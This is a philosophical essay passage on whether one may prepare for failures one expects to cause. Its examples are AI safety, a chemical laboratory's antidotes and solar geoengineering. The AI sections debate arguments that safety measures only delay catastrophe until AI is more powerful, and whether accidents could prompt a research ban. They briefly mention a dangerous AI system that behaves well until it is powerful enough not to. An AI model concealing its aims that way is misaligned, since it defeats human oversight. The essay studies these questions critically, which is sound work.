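This reasoning assumes that the climber will certainly fall, that a fall from higher up will certainly be worse, and that the chalk will certainly make her first fall a higher one. For AI, the system's power corresponds to height. Cappelen and colleagues suggest defining a failure as any event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, though they say other definitions would work. If all three assumptions hold, a safety measure that only postpones the first failure has lower expected utility than doing nothing.

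The argument still works if we only expect, rather than know for certain, that the chalk will lead to a higher fall and that a higher fall will be worse. There might be pillows on parts of the ground and spikes on others, so that a high fall occasionally turns out better than a low one. They then add a moral premise they call "common decency", that you shouldn't do something if you expect things to go worse as a result. They admit that some philosophers would deny that this always holds, for instance where someone has made a promise, but they doubt that denying it is the right way to answer the argument. Even this version assumes that a failure will happen at some point.

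The argument does not apply to every precaution. Sterilising surgical instruments does not help anyone build more dangerous ones, and locking a front door does not make burglars more capable.

Cappelen and colleagues group the possible replies under optimism, holism and mitigation. An optimist denies that failure is certain. She needs safety to improve faster than the danger grows, because merely making failures rarer tends to delay them until AI is more powerful. This is at least possible in theory. If the chance of a failure is 10% in the first decade and halves every decade after that, there is about an 81% chance that a failure never happens. If it stays at 10% a decade, a failure will eventually happen.

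They give three reasons to doubt that the risk would keep falling:

- **Bottlenecking.** Every safety measure depends somewhere on fallible people or devices, such as regulators, programmers or a switch that cuts the power, which limits how reliable it can be.
- **The perfection barrier.** Each step towards perfect safety is harder than the last, much as hitting the bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting a board ten times its size. Doing damage takes no such precision.
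- **Equilibrium fluctuation.** Even if AI helped with safety as much as it added to the danger, the balance would fluctuate, and a brief lapse would do more damage the later it came.

Bottlenecking seems the strongest of these, since it is hard to name a safety measure that no person or machine could get wrong. But it matters how low the risk can go. If it levels off at 1% a decade, failure is certain in the long run, but it would take 1,000 years on average, which gives people time to do a great deal, including deciding to stop.

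Holists accept that safety measures make the first failure worse but deny that we should focus on it. In one example, a terrorist is going to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first attack will kill 30,000 people instead of 2,000, but you should obviously still save it. Other holists hope that a serious first failure would teach people how to prevent later ones, or think that the benefits of AI outweigh even a catastrophe.

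Cappelen and colleagues object to the hope of learning from failure because, if chalk is a bad idea on one climb, it is a bad idea on every later climb too. They also think people would be too slow to apply the lessons. They find calculations that weigh AI's benefits against Armageddon too speculative to rely on. They are more hesitant about the village. They point out that its destruction might warn the town, so later disasters may not be fixed in advance, but they agree that such cases need careful thought about the whole sequence.

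The village case exposes what is probably the argument's weakest point. Falling from four feet is better for the climber only if she does not go straight back up. An AI company that has a small failure might fix the fault and carry on, and the world would then suffer both the small failure and the later large one. The argument needs a reason to think that an early failure would stop the company, or at least slow it down.

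Another objection is that halting development is itself a safety measure, and the one that some of the people most worried about AI are asking for. A halt is more like persuading the climber to come down than like supplying chalk. It would not raise the expected power of AI at the first failure, so the argument gives no reason to oppose it. Cappelen and colleagues could accept most of this, since they list a ban on certain kinds of AI research among the policies that might follow from their reasoning. Their argument applies only to measures that let development continue, though they describe it as an argument against "AI safety", which is usually a wider category.

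### A net under the climber

The defense of contingency planning is that it can reduce the harm a disaster does. Even if the climber will fall, and perhaps from higher up, a net can protect her, so a higher fall is not necessarily a worse one. The laboratory can defend its antidotes in the same way.

If safety measures raise the loss at the first failure from *L* to *L′*, a plan that removes a fraction *r* of the loss brings it back to *L* when (1 − *r*)*L′* = *L*. If the loss rises from 10 to 100, the plan has to remove 90% of it. A plan that removed half would leave a loss of 50, five times the loss from a first failure with no safety measures and no plan. If the loss rises to 1,000, the plan has to remove 99%. So a plan that was adequate for last year's systems may be far from adequate for this year's, even if it still removes the same fraction of the loss.

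Cappelen and colleagues do not object to ordinary mitigation unless it encourages faster development of more powerful AI. If we knew that an AI system would infect someone with a lethal virus tomorrow, their argument would not count against developing antivirals. But they doubt that mitigation can do much about a final catastrophe, because the three obstacles to optimism apply here too. Emergency responses also depend on fallible people and devices. They think the perfection barrier is even higher for response than for prevention, because damage is harder to undo than to avoid, and death cannot be undone at all. Anyone can make a ripple by throwing a rock into a pond, for example, but cancelling the ripple takes very fine control.

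These obstacles show only that a safety net might fail. One argument that it could do harm is that mitigation could affect when the system fails. If mitigation delays the failure, the system will be more powerful by then. Mitigation might also spread out the possible dates without changing their average, which raises the expected damage if each year of delay adds more damage than the last. For example, if the damage is the square of the number of years before the failure, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. With an even chance of a failure in year 5 or year 15, the damage is 25 or 225 units, an average of 125.

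The arithmetic is right, but it is less clear why a net would change when the climber falls. A net on the ground does not help her hold on, so it affects how high she gets only if she climbs more boldly because of it, or if someone who would have called her down lets her continue. Antidotes might make the laboratory more dangerous in the same ways, so a critic of the net needs the same kind of evidence. Cappelen and colleagues also discuss fixing handles to the rock, which make a fall less likely and give the climber something to grab if she slips. They accept that handles could be a great idea even though she may get higher with them, because the expected injury is smaller.

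If a failure killed everyone, nobody would be left to carry out the response plan, so *r* would be close to zero where the loss was greatest. Mitigation is a much better reason to plan for failures that are large enough to need a plan but leave enough people and working equipment to carry it out.

### Accidents as warnings

One way an early failure might end the climb is by frightening people into stopping. Cappelen and Hawthorne, two of the three philosophers who came up with the rock climber example, develop this idea with Simon Goldstein in *AI Survival Stories*. They sort the ways humanity might survive powerful AI, one of which is a worldwide ban on research that makes AI more capable. They think accidents are one of the more plausible routes to a ban. An accident could persuade governments that the danger is real and give rival countries something specific to agree on.

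Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne imagine an AI system capable of destroying a small city. A safety technology stops it, and nobody intervenes to stop AI from advancing. Some years later, companies build a more powerful system that can get around the same technology, and it destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, AI might have been banned in time. Cappelen and his coauthors infer that much AI safety research has a hidden downside, because preventing accidents also prevents the alarm they would have caused.

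An accident would raise the alarm only if it were large, clearly the fault of an AI system, and hard to blame on a feature that engineers could easily correct. Small accidents are likely, but accidents large enough to be persuasive are less so. A near miss might also be enough. This does not mean that people should let any particular accident happen, since preventing it spares the victims and may make hardly any difference to the chance of a ban.

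A rough calculation shows why this caution is needed. Suppose that losing a city of 100,000 people would raise the chance of a ban by one percentage point, and that a ban would lower the chance of human extinction by ten percentage points. In a world of eight billion people, losing the city would save an expected eight million lives, 80 times the city's population. These figures are all guesses, but someone who trusted them and cared only about the total number of lives saved would let the city be destroyed.

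Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne recommend what they call "accident leveraging", which means working to make it more likely that an accident or near miss leads to a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred, in *Automation and Its Discontents*, doubt that it is morally permissible to make serious accidents much more likely in order to win support for a ban that may never come and may not be needed. They also doubt that the strategy would work. Companies could present a small accident as a glitch they had already fixed, and a very large one might come too late. A dangerous AI system might also behave well until it was powerful enough not to have to, giving no warning. Campaigners who had done nothing to prevent an accident would struggle to make use of it, because people would find it hard to believe them.

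Sterri and Skjelbred would rather draw on the anger of workers who lose their jobs to automation. They admit that allowing these job losses is also ethically dubious, but consider it less dubious because people generally accept automation as benefiting almost everyone in the long run.

In their reply, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne say that they want to put more effort into turning an accident, once it has happened, into effective policy, and that they do not support causing accidents. They also do not think they are proposing to allow accidents in any morally important sense. Everyone allows accidents in a loose sense, since nobody does everything possible to prevent them. In the stricter sense, they suggest, a person allows an accident when he knows he could have prevented it and others would ordinarily expect him to help. They maintain that accident leveraging does not involve allowing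 accidents in this stricter sense, even if it makes them more likely.

This is a good answer for a campaigner who drafts a ban instead of doing safety research, because nobody was relying on her to prevent the accident. It is a weaker answer for a regulator, because the public expects regulators to prevent accidents. The original paper suggested that people who take accident leveraging seriously may have reason to prefer rules that make companies pay after an accident to rules that require a licence beforehand, partly because the former are less likely to prevent accidents. The answer does not help a laboratory at all, since everyone expects it to keep the agent in the building, and a director who believes that only a disaster would convince people to close her laboratory can close it herself.

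Accident leveraging is also a contingency plan, but it aims to end the dangerous activity rather than treat the injured. The laboratory could pursue both aims by stocking antidotes and binding itself to close permanently after any release, however few people died.

Another advantage of response over prevention is that it alerts people to the danger. Seals that work leave no sign that anything was about to go wrong. If the seals fail but the antidotes work, residents who heard the sirens and spent a night away from home will know that the agent escaped. They may conclude that the laboratory should close, or that the plan worked and the laboratory is safe to keep.

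## Planning around one's own foreseen wrongdoing

Some people would object to buying antidotes even if they had none of these side effects and the laboratory's staff were just as careful with them as without them. Imagine that the laboratory's director expects to cancel safety inspections when orders pile up in winter, and stocks antidotes for that reason. She seems to be treating her own carelessness as something outside her control, like bad weather. A critic might say that because she could refrain from canceling the inspections, it is wrong for her to plan as if she will cancel them.

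This objection does not depend on what the antidotes cause. It runs as follows:

1. The laboratory can avoid causing a release.
2. If it can avoid causing a release, it ought to.
3. Nobody may treat her own future wrongdoing as a fact to plan around when she could simply not do wrong.
4. Preparing for a release that one would wrongly cause means treating it as a fact of that kind.
5. So the laboratory may not prepare for a release.

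As long as the laboratory stays open, there is some chance of an accident even with perfect care, so the director cannot rule one out by acting well. The objection is therefore strongest against preparing for releases that would happen because she cancelled inspections. Even then, she controls only her own decisions, and a successor might cancel inspections after she retires.

Most people would agree that the laboratory ought to prevent a release if a weekly inspection is enough to do so. But the director can prepare for a release without treating it as settled. She can intend to keep up the inspections while admitting that she might not, just as a man can give a friend his car keys before a party without having decided to get drunk. The critic could reply that she shouldn't allow for even the possibility of skipping inspections, because doing them is up to her. So the objection depends mostly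 on the claim that people may not plan around wrongdoing they could avoid.

### What you could do and what you would do

Philosophers have argued about that claim since the 1970s, mostly with smaller examples. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) gives one in which your former partner invites you to their wedding. The best thing you can do is accept and be pleasant. But if you accept, you will freely choose to get drunk and ruin the day, which would be the worst outcome. Declining would be better than ruining the day but worse than attending and being pleasant. The question is whether you should accept.

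Possibilists think you should accept the wedding invitation. They hold that you ought to do something if it is part of the best course of action you could follow over the rest of your life, and you could go to the wedding and stay sober. Actualists think you should decline, because they compare what would actually happen if you accepted with what would happen if you declined. The two sides can agree about what you can do and what you will do, and still disagree about what you ought to do.

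The director faces a similar choice if she can't afford everything. Suppose weekly inspections would cut the yearly chance of a release from 2% to 0.2%. She could continue them, but she is going to cancel them. She has enough money either for antidotes, which would save 500 of the 1,000 people a release would otherwise kill, or for an ambulance for the town, which would save three lives a year in ordinary emergencies.

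| What she buys | Inspections | Expected deaths a year from releases | Lives the ambulance saves a year | Balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance | Kept up | 2 | 3 | 1 saved |
| Antidotes | Kept up | 1 | 0 | 1 lost |
| Antidotes | Cancelled | 10 | 0 | 10 lost |
| Ambulance | Cancelled | 20 | 3 | 17 lost |

A possibilist would tell her to buy the ambulance, because the best she can do is buy it and keep up the inspections. An actualist would tell her to buy the antidotes, because she will cancel the inspections whatever she buys. In winter, both would tell her not to cancel the inspections.

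The drawback of possibilism is that she could follow its advice today, cancel the inspections as expected, and lose seven more lives a year than if she had bought antidotes. The advice would be the same even if cancelling the inspections raised the chance of a release to 50%, because the best course open to her would still be to buy the ambulance and continue the inspections.

Possibilists reply that they are describing her unconditional obligation. She may also have a conditional obligation to buy antidotes, given that she won't inspect. They can even agree that a friend should advise her to buy antidotes. The philosopher Fred Feldman compares such a friend to someone dealing with a child who always does the opposite of what he is told. If hundreds of lives depend on the child turning right, nobody should tell him to turn right. This explains what the friend should say but doesn't help the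 director much, because she is asking what she herself should do.

The problem with actualism is that a bad disposition can excuse someone from a duty. The director would have a duty to buy the ambulance if she were reliable. Because she is unreliable, she doesn't have to buy it, and three people a year die as a result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a much worse example. A murderer could kill nobody today and nobody tomorrow, but if he kills nobody today, he will kill ten people tomorrow. If he kills one person today, he will kill nobody else. Actualism implies that he ought to kill one person today.

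Possibilists can let people off too easily as well. Suppose the director could hire, at no cost, an outside inspector who would stop her from cancelling inspections. She could do equally well by not cancelling them, so a possibilist has to say that she may choose not to hire him. An actualist would say that she should hire him.

A third view, securitism, considers only the failures you can't prevent by what you decide now. Suppose one director has decided to cancel the inspections but would continue them if she changed her mind today. Another sincerely intends to continue them but will give in by December, whatever she resolves today. On this view, the first should change her mind and buy the ambulance, while the second should buy antidotes. This seems right about the first director, who is presenting a decision as a forecast. Critics of securitism say that it can still excuse people because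 of their vices and sometimes require terrible acts. They have a point, since the second director is excused from buying the ambulance because she will give in.

### Principles that cannot all be true

Neither side has won, and the philosopher Derek Baker, in *Knowing Yourself*, thinks that ordinary morality is to blame. His main example is Bob, who has just lost a tennis match and is furious. He ought to shake his opponent's hand. If he goes near him, though, he will punch him, and he will do it freely, out of bad temper rather than a compulsion. Baker argues that most of us believe four things that can't all be true of Bob:

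- If a situation would lead you to do wrong, even freely, you have decisive moral reason to avoid it, so long as you sacrifice nothing more important.
- What you have most moral reason to do is right, unless you cannot meet all your obligations.
- An act that would otherwise be wrong does not become right because you would freely have done something worse instead.
- People like Bob can meet all their obligations.

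Bob has decisive reason to walk away, so walking away is right. But it is also rude, and it is right only because he would otherwise throw a punch. He can't claim that every option is wrong, because he could shake hands peacefully.

The excuse looks worse when the stakes are higher. In another of Baker's examples, Sarah can save everyone in a power plant by holding down a lever, but it has a spider on it and she is afraid of spiders. If she tries, she will give up and everyone will die. If she sounds the alarm and runs, half will survive. Baker thinks she can't justify letting half her colleagues die by pointing out that she would otherwise have let them all die.

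Baker concludes that actualists and possibilists prove little by showing that the other side's view has absurd consequences, because any consistent view will conflict with something we believe. But his puzzle arises only when avoiding the worse wrong means doing something that would otherwise be wrong. Walking away is rude to Bob's opponent, and running away abandons half of Sarah's colleagues. Buying antidotes is not usually wrong in itself. If the director can pay for them out of profits, she neglects nobody, and all four of Baker's principles allow the purchase. The puzzle returns if she owes the town an ambulance and can't afford both.

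Baker's preferred solution is to treat self-control as an imperfect skill, like hitting a bullseye. On this view, Bob is completely free only to try to keep his temper, and he might fail, so he has a good reason to stay away. Baker admits that this changes our ordinary idea of freedom. The change may be easier to accept for a company than for a person, because a director can order inspections for the next ten years but can't guarantee that every manager will carry them out. A careless company could also use this view as an excuse. Baker answers that society may still hold people accountable when their control is imperfect, because that gives them a reason to improve it.

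### Predicting your own failures

The director has to decide what to do with her forecast, whichever theory of obligation is right. In *Self-Prediction In Practical Reasoning*, Stephen White considers the problem from the point of view of the person making the forecast. He imagines a friend who has come into money and announces that he will probably gamble it away. The friend agrees that it would be better to save it, but says he is only predicting what he will do, and that anyone who knows him would predict the same. Something is wrong with this, because the friend is speculating about something he ought to decide.

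White thinks people should sometimes rely on predictions of their own free choices. Suppose it would be nice to phone your mother on Mother's Day, but your calls usually end with you saying something cruel. You could be kind to her this time, but you probably won't be. White thinks you should probably send an email instead. People with flaws have a responsibility to manage them, which they can't do without predicting when they will act on them.

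One argument for a ban is that the probability of your choosing something doesn't help you decide whether to choose it. If you are deciding whether to get out of bed, the fact that you will probably stay is not a reason to stay or to get up. White accepts this, but the point applies only to the choice you are making now. What you will probably say on the phone is relevant to the earlier choice of whether to call.

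Berislav Marušić defends a much stricter view in *Evidence and Agency* (2015). He thinks that when something is up to us, we should settle whether we will do it by considering the reasons for and against it. Someone who settles it by looking at her track record is guilty of what he calls "epistemic evasion". She treats the matter as if it were not up to her, and so fails to take responsibility for it. On this view, the director who looks up how often she has cancelled inspections, and concludes that she will cancel them again, is acting in a kind of bad faith.

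White replies that the director can admit that she can't settle the matter today and still accept that she will be responsible in December. She doubts that today's resolution will last, but she can say now that if it doesn't, she will be the one who abandoned it. White agrees with Marušić that being unable to rely on your own decisions is a failing, but he thinks that the person has to face this failing and that taking it into account is not itself a mistake.

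Marušić also worries that people who rely on predictions will stop giving their reasons the weight they deserve. White answers with the case of Green, who has committed a serious crime and is standing outside a police station. He knows that if he goes in to confess, he will probably leave without a word. Confessing may matter so much that he should go in anyway. Similarly, the director should probably begin the inspections even if she doubts they will last the winter.

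Marušić does allow some planning. John Schwenkler and Marshall Bierson explain in *Rules, Rights, and Hedges* that Marušić would let a habitual gambler stay out of casinos, because staying out is a way of carrying out his decision not to gamble. He would also let people consider how hard a decision would be to keep. Hiring an outside inspector could count as a way of carrying out the director's decision to keep up the inspections. Antidotes are harder to defend in this way, because they don't help her inspect anything and are useful only after she has failed to.

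Schwenkler and Bierson's best objection to Marušić is that he has us judge ourselves by a different standard from the one we apply to everyone else. Suppose you are offered a well-paid job as a firefighter, but you are much less brave than the person who would take it if you declined. If a friend in your position asked for advice, you would consider the chance that his courage would fail. It would be strange to ignore the same chance in your own case, when other people's lives depend on it. Similarly, if the town is allowed to buy antidotes because it expects the director to cancel inspections, it is hard to see why she shouldn't be allowed to buy them for the same reason.

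### Protecting other people or profiting

If the director may use predictions about herself, she could use them to calculate expected value. Let *q* be the chance that she cancels the inspections. The antidotes would save ten lives a year if she cancels the inspections and one if she doesn't, so on average they would save 10*q* + (1 − *q*), or 1 + 9*q*. This is more than the three lives the ambulance would save if *q* is greater than two-ninths, or about 22%, so she could have a reason to buy antidotes without being sure that she will cancel the inspections.

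White rejects this as a general method because of cases like Pierre's. A friend has told Pierre an embarrassing secret. Pierre is bad at keeping secrets and will almost certainly reveal this one eventually, so he decides to reveal it now, when doing so will impress some popular people. His decision is correct by this method, but he is plainly wrong to betray his friend.

Selfishness doesn't explain what is wrong. White thinks Pierre would be just as wrong if he told the secret to cheer somebody up. What matters is whether his reason for telling it is one that he would have had to set aside if he were a better friend. White's rule compares three courses of action:

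- **The best course**, such as phoning your mother and being kind, or keeping the secret for good.
- **The fallback**, such as sending an email, or telling the secret now.
- **The failed attempt**, such as phoning and being cruel, or keeping the secret for a while and then telling it to no benefit.

Some reasons for choosing the fallback over the failed attempt are also reasons for choosing it over the best course. White says these don't count. You may choose the fallback only if the remaining reasons justify it, given how likely you are to fail.

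Your mother's feelings are a reason to prefer an email to a cruel call, but not to a kind one, so they count in favor of emailing if you expect to be cruel on the phone. Impressing people is a reason for Pierre to tell the secret now instead of later, but it is equally a reason to tell it instead of keeping it. His duty to his friend outweighs that reason, even if he expects to betray her later. He could have a better reason to tell it now, for example if he would otherwise blurt it out later in a way that did far more damage to her reputation.

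White calls this an "anti-opportunism constraint". Without it, a person's flaws could give her benefits that a better person would have to give up. Although White did not devise it for disaster planning, it suggests testing a contingency plan by asking whether it protects other people from the planner's failure or lets the planner benefit from that failure.

Antidotes for the town and a fund to compensate the victims both pass the test. The director would fail it if she cancelled this month's inspections to save money, reasoning that she would cancel them by December anyway, or if she planned to buy her neighbours' houses cheaply after an evacuation.

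Many plans do some of both. Antidotes, for example, might protect the residents and also help the laboratory get a licence. White's rule does not forbid the director to buy them, but she may not count the licence in their favour if she could get it only by planning for her own negligence. She needs enough reason to buy the antidotes even without the licence. Passing this test makes the plan permissible, but it does not excuse her for cancelling the inspections, and the residents may still trust her less once they learn that she expects to be negligent. The same test can be applied to a civilisation that prepares to cool the planet because it expects not to cut its emissions, although no single person there could make those cuts.

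White describes one case that his constraint does not catch. Patty is giving up smoking but keeps an almost full packet of cigarettes, because she will probably start again and a new packet would cost $10. A more determined person would not have to give up that saving, but Patty is making it easier to fail. Keeping an expensive ashtray for the same reason seems less bad, since an ashtray is hardly a temptation. White is unsure whether this calls for a second constraint or whether the higher chance of a relapse is enough to explain it. This may not matter in practice, because either way a plan is worse if it makes the failure more likely. A reduced inspection timetable, ready for busy months, is like Patty's cigarettes, while antidotes in the town hospital are like the ashtray unless they make the staff careless.

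Schwenkler and Bierson think White's constraint excludes too much. They change the firefighter case so that you are also slightly weaker than the next candidate, but not so much weaker that taking the job would be wrong if you were brave. Public safety is then a reason to decline the job even if you would do it bravely. Because this reason favours the fallback over the best course, White's constraint seems to stop you from counting it at all, even though your cowardice could get people killed.

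The director has this problem. The antidotes would save one life a year even if she kept up the inspections, so the residents' safety is a reason to prefer the antidotes to the best course. If she therefore had to ignore the residents' safety, the constraint would forbid the plan it seemed to support. White could perhaps answer by dividing the reason. When the inspections lapse, the antidotes save ten lives a year, nine more than when she keeps the inspections up. The extra nine are in danger only because of her failure, so saving them is no reason to prefer the antidotes to the best course. Nine is still more than the three the ambulance would save. This answer goes beyond what White says, but it fits his purpose, because the director gains nothing from those nine lives.

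Schwenkler and Bierson explain Pierre's mistake differently, using an idea from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Some considerations are about good or bad results, such as not moving a book because the shelf would fall. Others are rules, rights and promises, which limit the options you may consider. A chess player who has already moved her king can't castle, however much it would help her. A promise also excludes some reasons for breaking it, though perhaps not all. Pierre owes his friend silence, so the chance to impress people isn't a reason he may weigh. If he had only bet someone $20 that he could keep a harmless secret, he could sensibly decide to lose the bet at a good moment.

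This gives a simpler defence of the antidotes. Buying them breaks no rule or promise, so when the director weighs their benefits she may take her own unreliability into account, as she would anyone else's. If the law requires inspections, or she has promised the town to carry them out, expecting to cancel them later does not entitle her to cancel them early. White's account and theirs agree about both cases, but White's has the advantage of explaining what is wrong with planning to make money from a disaster when no particular rule forbids it.

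### Duties that begin when another is broken

The director can consistently say that the laboratory must not cause a release and give instructions for what it must do if it causes one, though the critic may still feel that she is contradicting herself. Her instructions express a contrary-to-duty obligation, which applies only if another obligation has been broken. Such obligations are common. For example, people ought to keep their promises, and someone who breaks one ought to apologise.

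They are surprisingly hard to put into logic. In 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm described a man who ought to go and help his neighbours. It ought to be the case that, if he goes, he tells them he is coming. If he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming. And he doesn't go. There is nothing contradictory about this story. But if we write *O* for "it ought to be that", *g* for "he goes" and *t* for "he tells them", a natural translation is:

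*O*(*g*), *O*(*g* → *t*), not-*g* → *O*(not-*t*), not-*g*.

In standard deontic logic, the usual formal theory of obligation, *O*(*g*) and *O*(*g* → *t*) together imply that he ought to tell them. The other two statements imply that he ought not to. These conclusions contradict each other in the theory, so either the translation or the theory must be wrong.

Many logicians respond by treating a conditional obligation as a separate kind of statement. They write *O*(*a* | *b*) to mean that *a* is true in the best of the situations in which *b* is true. The laboratory's possible situations, from best to worst, are no release and no evacuation, an evacuation without a release, a release with an evacuation, and a release without one. There is no release in the best situation overall, so the laboratory ought not to cause one. Among the situations with a release, the best includes an evacuation,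 so if there is a release, the laboratory ought to evacuate the town. Both obligations can hold because each depends on the best situation in a different set.

A second puzzle, which James Forrester published in 1984, bears more directly on the worry that planning for a disaster permits causing it. Smith ought not to murder Jones, but if he does murder him, he ought to do it gently. Suppose he does murder him. Then it seems to follow that he ought to murder him gently. Murdering Jones gently entails murdering him, and according to a standard principle, if you ought to do one thing and it entails another, you ought to do the other, so Smith ought to murder Jones.

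If Smith murders Jones, he ought to do it gently. This doesn't give Smith an unconditional duty to murder Jones gently, because he could still leave Jones alone. Derek Baker cites a similar example from Lloyd Humberstone, in which you are going to stab the person next to you and are wondering whether to use a long knife or a short one. The short one would be better, but it doesn't follow that you ought to stab him with it. Anyone who argues that instructions for a release imply approval of the release is making a similar mistake.

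Evacuating a town also differs from choosing a short knife because the knife is part of the stabbing, while the evacuation is a separate act that the laboratory can perform without causing a catastrophe. A list of the least dangerous inspections to cancel would be more like the short knife. If the director is going to cancel some inspections, she should cancel those, but drawing up the list is already part of planning the wrong.

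The laboratory has to prepare before it has broken any duty, because it can't buy antidotes during a release. The critic could object that the duty to limit the harm doesn't exist yet, and that the director can ensure it never will by closing the laboratory. That is true, and she may close it. But if she keeps it open, she knows that she may come to owe the residents a rescue that she can't provide unless she prepares now. Similarly, someone who borrows money for a risky trip can't excuse herself from setting aside the repayment by saying that she could have stayed at home.

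The philosopher Michael McKinsey's theory of levels of obligation helps show how much the plan is worth morally. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ben can press one of three buttons, which kill one, two and three people respectively, or press none and kill nobody. If he presses the button that kills three, he breaks his primary duty to press nothing, as well as secondary and tertiary duties to press one of the less deadly buttons instead. If he presses the one that kills two, he breaks only two duties. Similarly, if the laboratory ought to close, staying open with antidotes still breaks its primary duty, but is a smaller failure than staying open without them.

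### Forestalling a wrong and contriving an excuse

Lawyers meet the same problems when someone takes steps to prevent his own crime, or arranges to have a defence for it. In *Preempting Oneself*, the legal scholar Leo Katz (1999) tells the story of Arthur MacArthur, an American army captain in New Orleans. A cotton broker offered him a large sum of cash and a night with a beautiful woman for the illegal use of army transport. MacArthur reported the offer to Washington, handed over the money and asked for an immediate transfer, explaining, "They are getting close to my price."

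Katz then supposes that the army refuses, and that MacArthur deliberately commits a minor offence so that the army will move him as a punishment. Preventing his own wrongdoing in this way seems acceptable if the offence is trivial and harms nobody. The director might likewise file her paperwork late so that the regulator suspends her licence before winter.

Katz's "gateway sin" paradox shows that this must have some limit. Suppose a man can save ten lives, at great risk to himself, only if he first tortures a child. Katz thinks the man might end his life with a better moral record than someone who did neither, but that he still should not torture the child, at least if morality forbids doing such things for the sake of good results. So the director can't justify a serious wrong now by counting the later wrongs it would keep her from committing. Buying antidotes isn't wrong, so it needs no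 such justification.

Katz also asks whether there is a duty to prevent one's own wrongdoing. Suppose MacArthur stays at his post, keeps warning his superiors that he is weakening, and finally takes the bribe. He could still have refused it, so he is probably to blame, though less than an officer who saw the danger and told nobody. His superiors deserve some of the blame too. A director who tells the regulator that she doesn't trust herself to keep up the inspections gives the regulator a chance to send someone else.

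The law is much more reluctant to let people act against the predicted wrongs of others. Katz quotes the philosopher Robert Nozick, who compares two threats with the same probability. If a country is about to use a device that has a 2.5% chance of conquering its neighbour, the neighbour is allowed to attack in self-defence. It is not allowed to attack merely because the country is growing stronger, even if experts also put the chance of a later invasion at 2.5%. The second risk still depends on what people will choose to do. Katz assumes that non-consequentialists will consider those people innocent until they have begun to do wrong, however likely they are to do it.

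This is a good reason not to imprison the director just because most directors like her cancel inspections, but it is not a reason to go without antidotes. Buying them punishes nobody and takes away none of her choices, so the town may do it on the basis of a prediction that would not justify prosecuting her. If she buys them herself, she has little reason to complain that she was not presumed innocent, because she made that judgment herself.

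Someone who plans to do wrong can also plan a defence for it. Claire Finkelstein and Leo Katz, in *Contrived Defenses and Deterrent Threats*, discuss defendants who create the conditions of their own defence, a problem German lawyers call *actio libera in causa*. One man drinks until he is no longer responsible for his actions so that he can commit a crime in that state. Another starts a forest fire so that he can justify burning someone else's property as a firebreak. They also consider people who foresee the danger without intending it, such as a driver who knows he is prone to epileptic seizures.

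The traditional solution is to base responsibility on the earlier act. A man who gets drunk in order to kill is still in control of himself when he starts drinking, so the law can treat the drinking much as it would treat pulling a trigger. American law sometimes takes a similar approach. Under the Model Penal Code, an influential set of proposed criminal laws, someone who recklessly or negligently creates an emergency can't plead necessity against a charge that requires only recklessness or negligence.

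Finkelstein and Katz point out that looking back to an earlier act doesn't always establish guilt. Suppose a thief has a hypnotist send him into a building to steal. He is responsible when he visits the hypnotist but not when he enters the building, and the law usually requires the act and the guilty state of mind to occur together. It may also be hard to show that the earlier act caused the later harm in the way the law requires, as when a man drinks hoping he will then kill someone.

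A laboratory's emergency plan might include burning a neighbour's crops to stop an escaped agent from spreading. If the director arranged a release to give herself an excuse to destroy the crops, a court should not accept that excuse. If she caused the release negligently, by cancelling inspections, she still ought to burn the crops, because more people will die if she doesn't. The court can punish her for the negligence and make her pay the neighbour for the crops, without treating the burning as a second crime.

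## The dispute over preparing solar geoengineering

The most widely discussed form of solar geoengineering would use aircraft or cannons to put sulphate particles into the stratosphere. The particles would reflect a little sunlight into space and cool the planet, as the haze from a large volcanic eruption does.

Solar geoengineering fits the question because the people who may need the remedy are also causing the harm. Countries could burn less fossil fuel, and some scientists want to develop an emergency way to cool the planet in case they don't. This resembles a laboratory designing an antidote to an agent it is still growing. But unlike in a laboratory, no director can order global emissions to stop, and most of the people who would live under the artificial cooling haven't been born.

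Cooling the planet with reflective particles would work only as long as someone kept replacing them. Andrews, Delton and Kline (2024), in *Climate Games*, recount that the eruption of Mount Tambora in 1815 lowered global temperatures by about half a degree Celsius, but temperatures were back to normal by 1819. A deliberate programme would have to renew the particles for decades or even centuries. Gardiner (2010), in *Is “Arming the Future” with Geoengineering Really the Lesser Evil?*, warns that if the programme stopped, the warming it had masked would return quickly and could do more damage than gradual warming would have. The particles would also not remove carbon dioxide, so the oceans would continue to become more acidic.

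### Arming the future

Paul Crutzen, a Nobel Prize-winning climate scientist, made the case for solar geoengineering in August 2006. *Green Moral Hazards* (Wagner and Zizzamia 2021) credits his article with breaking a taboo that researchers had imposed on themselves. Crutzen called cutting emissions "by far the preferred way" to deal with the problem, but he thought attempts to cut them had been "grossly unsuccessful" and that hoping for decisive action was "a pious wish". Global carbon emissions had grown by almost 30% between 1990 and 2005.

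Gardiner sets out the reasoning in nine steps and calls it the "Arm the Future" argument:

1. Cutting emissions is by far the best way to deal with climate change.
2. Countries have made little progress in cutting them over the past 15 years or so.
3. There is little reason to expect this to change soon.
4. Without very great progress soon, people may one day, probably at least fifty years from now, have to choose between a climate catastrophe and geoengineering.
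5. Both are bad.
6. Geoengineering is less bad.
7. So people who have to choose between them should choose geoengineering.
8. They won't be able to choose it unless serious research begins soon.
9. So serious research should begin now.

Others had reasoned this way before Crutzen. The climate scientist Stephen Schneider, who mostly opposed geoengineering, recalled that a similar argument had overcome the doubts of a US National Academy of Sciences panel in 1992.

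Proponents of the Arm the Future argument accept that geoengineering is bad but give a weighty reason for studying it anyway. Their argument is more persuasive than two others for geoengineering. One is that spraying particles costs far less than replacing the world's power stations. Gardiner answers that nobody decides whether to have brain surgery by looking at the price of the knife. The other is that knowledge is worth having for its own sake. Ralph Cicerone, then president of the National Academy, gave this as part of his case for letting scientists study geoengineering freely while agreeing not to test or use it. Gardiner replies that research projects compete for money, that counting every blade of grass in Washington State would also add to knowledge, and that institutions set up to develop something usually want to see it finished.

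### Is this the right emergency?

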